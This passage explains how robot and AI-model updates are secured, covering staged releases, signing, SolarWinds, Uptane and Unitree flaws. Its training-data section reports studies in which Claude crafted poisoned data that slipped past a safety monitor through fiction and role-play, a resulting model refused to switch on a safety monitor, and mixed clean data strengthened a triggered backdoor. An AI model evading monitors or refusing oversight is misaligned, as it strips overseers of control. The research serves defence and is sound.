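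GPT-5 later gave fewer sycophantic answers than GPT-4o, which suggests that measuring the fault helped OpenAI to reduce it. That doesn't show whether the new rules would stop the release of a model with a fault that nobody has named. The simulation with old conversations may help, because researchers can search the new model's answers for unfamiliar problems before releasing it. The 92% result is unusually good evidence for a release reform, since the researchers committed to their predictions before checking them against real use. But it measures how well OpenAI can predict changes in known kinds of misbehaviour, and the company still has to decide how much misbehaviour to allow.

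Anthropic's experience suggests that reforms tend to address the previous failure. In September 2025 it promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks of the systems that run its models. Half a year later, three changes to Claude Code made the product worse, and none of them was a fault in those systems. The company then promised to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to add a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might make the assistant less capable.

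It also tried its AI code reviewer on the change that had caused the forgetfulness bug. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. Cloudflare also uses AI reviewers, which check new code against rules drawn from its past incidents. Code review can catch a bug before it appears in a canary group, so it may help most with the rare faults that staging misses. One bug found in hindsight is too little evidence to estimate how many such faults it would catch.

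### Small robot fleets

Many young robotics companies still update their robots by hand. An engineer visits or connects to one robot at a time, installs the software and watches the robot move for a minute. The update spreads slowly, but without the checks that make a staged release useful. Some robots miss an update, others get a local correction that nobody records, and after a while the company can't tell which version each robot runs. It then can't compare the new version with the old one, or know which version to restore.

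Even with good records, a small fleet makes a poor canary group because rare faults take too long to appear. Suppose a company has 100 warehouse robots that each work 16 hours a day, and an update introduces a fault that appears once in 10,000 hours. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the company needs about 30,000 hours of operation. Five robots would take just over a year, and all 100 would take 19 days. The company would have to find most such faults in simulation or on test robots, where engineers can block a camera or cut a connection hundreds of times a day.

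## When an attacker controls the update

A company that updates its robots over the air can correct all of them within days, but an attacker who takes control of the update system can reprogram all of them just as fast. If the company updates each robot by hand, an attacker may have to break into each one separately.

Staged release protects against mistakes better than it does against attackers. An attacker can write an update that does nothing unusual until a chosen date, and a canary group will show no failures before then. Engineers therefore need other ways to check updates.

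### From the programmer to the machine

Every update passes through five steps, which engineers call a chain of trust because each step relies on the ones before it.

| Step | What an attacker could do there | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | Slip in a harmful change | A second person reviews every change |
| Building the program from the code | Swap the code during the build | Two separate systems build it and compare the results |
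| Signing | Approve harmful software | Several keys, kept in different places |
| Distributing | Withhold updates, or send old ones again | Version numbers and expiry dates |
| Installing | Make the machine skip its checks | A start-up program that accepts only signed software |

A digital signature lets a machine check who approved an update, even if the update came through a server that an attacker controls. The maker creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it puts in every machine. Before release, the maker runs the update through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, h. Even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different h. In RSA, a widely used method, the public key consists of two numbers, N and e, and the private key is a third, d. The maker calculates the signature

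s = h^d mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. The machine works out h from the file it received, and installs the file only if

s^e mod N = h

If N = 3233, e = 17 and d = 2753, an update whose hash is 2790 gets the signature 65. The machine calculates 65¹⁷ mod 3233, which is 2790, and accepts the update. If someone had altered the file, its hash would no longer match. An attacker would normally need d to forge a signature, and anyone who can factor N can easily find d. The prime factors here are 61 and 53, but a real N has more than 600 digits.

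### Signed and still malicious

A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key approved a file, but not that the file is harmless. In 2020, intruders took advantage of this to attack customers of SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion program monitors computer networks. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The intruders had entered the system that built Orion. During a build, their software replaced one source code file with a version containing a back door, a hidden way in, and then restored the original. The company's programmers saw nothing wrong in their own code, and SolarWinds signed the finished program. Up to 18,000 customers installed it from March 2020 onwards. The back door stayed inactive for up to two weeks before contacting the intruders, who then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.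 The security company FireEye discovered the back door in December while investigating a break-in to its own network.

If SolarWinds had built Orion on two separate systems and compared the results, the swap would have shown up as a difference, unless the intruders had entered both systems. This check works only if the same code always produces exactly the same program. Engineers can arrange that for ordinary software, but it is much harder for a large neural network. Two training runs on the same data usually produce slightly different weights, so a difference doesn't show that anyone interfered.

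### Dividing the keys

The Update Framework, a design hosted by the Linux Foundation, aims to keep updates secure even if an attacker takes over the server or steals signing keys. A version for cars, Uptane, likewise divides signing among several roles, so that a thief with one key does not necessarily control the whole system. Uptane has four such roles:

- Targets signs the hash and size of each piece of software.
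- Snapshot signs a list of what the maker released together, which stops an attacker from combining new steering software with old brake software.
- Timestamp signs a statement of whether anything new is available. The statement soon expires, so a car can notice that somebody is blocking its updates.
- Root signs the list of valid keys for all the roles and can replace a stolen one.

A server needs the timestamp key constantly, which makes that key the easiest to steal, but a thief could not use it to approve new software. The maker rarely needs the root key, so it can lock that key in a safe and require several people to sign. Suppose five people each hold a root key, any three must sign, and each key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year. The chance that a thief gets at least three is about 1 in 13,000 if the thefts are independent, but 2% if all five keys are on one computer.

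Uptane also separates approving software from choosing who gets it. One server, the image repository, holds all the approved software. A second, the director, selects what each car should install, and the car installs it only if the two servers' records match. An attacker who took over only the director could choose among approved programs but could not add one. In Uptane's example, a supplier signs new software for a brake module, and the carmaker adds it to the image repository. But if an intruder had altered that software before the supplier signed it, as happened at SolarWinds, both servers would list the harmful version and the car would install it.

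Old software is useful to an attacker too, because it has a valid signature and may have a known fault. To block this attack, machines can be set to reject any version older than the one installed. That would also block the maker's own rollbacks, so a maker that wants to restore an older version has to sign it again under a higher version number.

### Replacing the signature method

An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could factor N, calculate the private key and sign anything. Post-quantum signatures depend on mathematical problems that, as far as anyone knows, such a computer could not solve quickly. In 2022 the US National Security Agency published a timetable for moving national-security systems to these signatures, starting with software and firmware signing. Those systems were to prefer the new signatures by 2025 and use only those by 2030. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked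 robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that, after AI developers found new weaknesses, big American technology companies urged everyone to adopt stronger encryption in general, without singling out updates.

A robot already in service can check only the old kind of signature, so the update that lets it check the new kind must carry an old signature. The maker therefore has to send that update before anyone can forge old signatures. After that, the robot could not tell the maker's update from a forgery, and a technician would have to update it in person. If the old public key is in a chip that nobody can rewrite, the robot may need new hardware.

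### Training data that passes inspection

A signature on model weights shows that nobody has changed them since the developer signed them. It does not protect against harmful training data, which can come from websites, contractors, customers or other models. Even data that nobody intended as an attack can change a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of that data, so developers screen their data before training.

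In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested one such screen at Anthropic. They asked Claude to produce training examples that would get past a monitor much like the company's own and still make a small research model misbehave. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

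Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026) describes the rules for the training sets Claude wrote. Each set had up to 5,000 examples and failed if the monitor flagged more than 10% of them or more than 100 in total, so the limit for a full set was 2%. Claude produced thousands of sets over several runs. Usually, every answer in a set did what the user had asked, so no single example looked wrong, and the harmful pattern emerged only across thousands of examples. One set was about a school of natural beekeeping in which the keeper interferes with the hive as little as possible. A model trained on it later called a safety monitor a device for policing thought and refused to switch it on.

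The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker. A real attacker would probably not be able to practise on the monitor, and would have to make the data resemble a developer's training data. Screening is only one of Anthropic's defences, and the company never deployed the resulting models. The experiment still shows that a monitor can approve data that makes a model misbehave. Anthropic can use the examples to improve its monitors.

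In these tests, the small model was fine-tuned only on harmful data. Adding a large amount of good data can make the harm worse instead of diluting it, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers. Each request mentioned the name Michael, and the lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists, written without the German instruction in response to requests that mentioned another name or no name. The model trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

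Behaviour that appears only in response to such a trigger is called a backdoor. The researchers got a weaker one with examples of reward hacking, each paired with an instruction that asked for it:

| Training data | Misaligned answers under that instruction |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.3% |
| Reward-hacking examples only | 6.7% |
| 20% reward-hacking examples, 80% clean | 15.7% |

The model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time under an ordinary instruction, so a standard test would have found almost no misalignment.

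Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that Michael and the number task always occur together in the first 5,000 lists, so training can link German to the task and largely ignore the name. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)]

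Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% for the 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the effect, so the fact that 76% is close to the measured 72% is not separate evidence.

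A developer who tests a batch of data by training on it alone could therefore approve a batch that becomes harmful in a larger mixture. The good examples in a later correction might even supply the missing contrast, although the study did not test that. The share of bad data is also not a reliable guide to the danger. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents produced a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights, regardless of the amount of clean data.

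When the researchers removed the names from all the examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions of the experiment. This suggests that developers could defend against the effect by removing tags and templates that show which source an example came from, but nobody has yet tested whether this works in practice. The researchers used small language models and did not test pretraining or the full fine-tuning of larger ones.

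### The same key in every robot

An attacker can also bypass the maker's update system if the robots have another way in. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. They found that an outsider could take full control through the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up the robot's Wi-Fi. The secret encryption keys that should have protected this connection were part of the software and identical in every unit, so anybody who extracted them from one robot had the keys for all of them.

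The researchers nonetheless called the G1's security architecture the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the flaw also affected another humanoid and two robot dogs. An infected robot could infect others within Bluetooth range, so a harmful program could spread without passing through Unitree's servers.

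Unitree replied on 29 September 2025, nine days after the disclosure, that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" (Ammon News' *Unitree humanoid robots send data to China every 5 minutes*). Mayoral-Vilches complained in PC Gamer that the company had ignored earlier reports and attempts to contact it.

In August 2026, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed new flaws in the G1 EDU, one of which again allowed an attack that began over Bluetooth. The attacker now needed a key for the particular robot, but Unitree's cloud service gave out these keys without checking who owned the robot, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026). Unitree fixed the service in July, before the disclosure. That one change on its servers protected every robot against new key requests of this kind without owners having to install anything, but it did not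 help where somebody had already obtained a key.

It is less clear whether the robots' own software was fixed. Fakti.bg's *Serious security flaw in humanoid robots could lead to a "machine uprising"* reports that Unitree paid Laflamme $5,000 and had released its first updates. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* reports that, as of 27 August, nobody had publicly confirmed a corrected version, so owners did not know which version to install to be safe.

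Some makers limit the damage by giving each robot its own key, as Boston Dynamics does with its robot dog Spot (Sabouri, 2026, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*). The servers also have to limit what each key can do. Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* reports that SharkNinja's cloud system accepted a certificate from one robot vacuum for communicating with others. The researcher who found the flaw saw more than 1.5 million devices in a day, of which about 673,000 seemed to support remote commands. He told SharkNinja in March 2026, but the company had not released a fix when the article appeared months later. Owners could not fix the flaw themselves because it was in the company's servers.

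### Closing the update route

Owners can protect machines from a hijacked update by disconnecting them from the network, but known faults then remain until a technician comes to fix them. SolarWinds customers who had neglected to update Orion avoided the back door in 2020, but the soldiers at Dhahran died in 1991 while corrected software was still on its way to their Patriot battery.

Let F be the number of faults a year that the maker would otherwise correct over the air, and T the extra days that each would last without the network. Count a day with an ordinary fault as one unit of harm. Let g be the yearly chance that somebody hijacks the update system, and H the harm that a hijacking would do to each machine's owner and surroundings. Closing the route is better if

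g × H > F × T

With invented figures of four faults a year, 90 extra days per fault and a 1% chance of a hijacking, H would have to exceed 36,000, or about a century of days with an ordinary fault. For a warehouse robot whose usual fault is stopping in an aisle, a hijacking that injured people could easily be that bad. The case for closing the update route is much weaker for a car whose fault is driving past stopped school buses. Averages also don't reflect that a hijacking could strike every machine in the same hour.

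Disconnecting a robot from the internet does not close its other connections. A G1 that its owner has taken offline might still accept Bluetooth commands and would not receive the update that corrects the flaw.

Makers can reduce H without giving up fast corrections. They can limit a robot's speed and force in hardware, which no update can change. They can also use one key for new software and another for a command that only makes robots stop. Someone who stole the second key could stop the whole fleet but could not control its movements. For household robots that would mostly be a nuisance, but stopped robotaxis can block streets, as they did in San Francisco.

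Owners could also install urgent security fixes at once and wait a week or two before installing ordinary updates, in case somebody else discovers a problem. But an attacker who controls the update system can label a harmful update as urgent. And waiting two weeks would have done little against the SolarWinds back door, which went unnoticed for about nine months.
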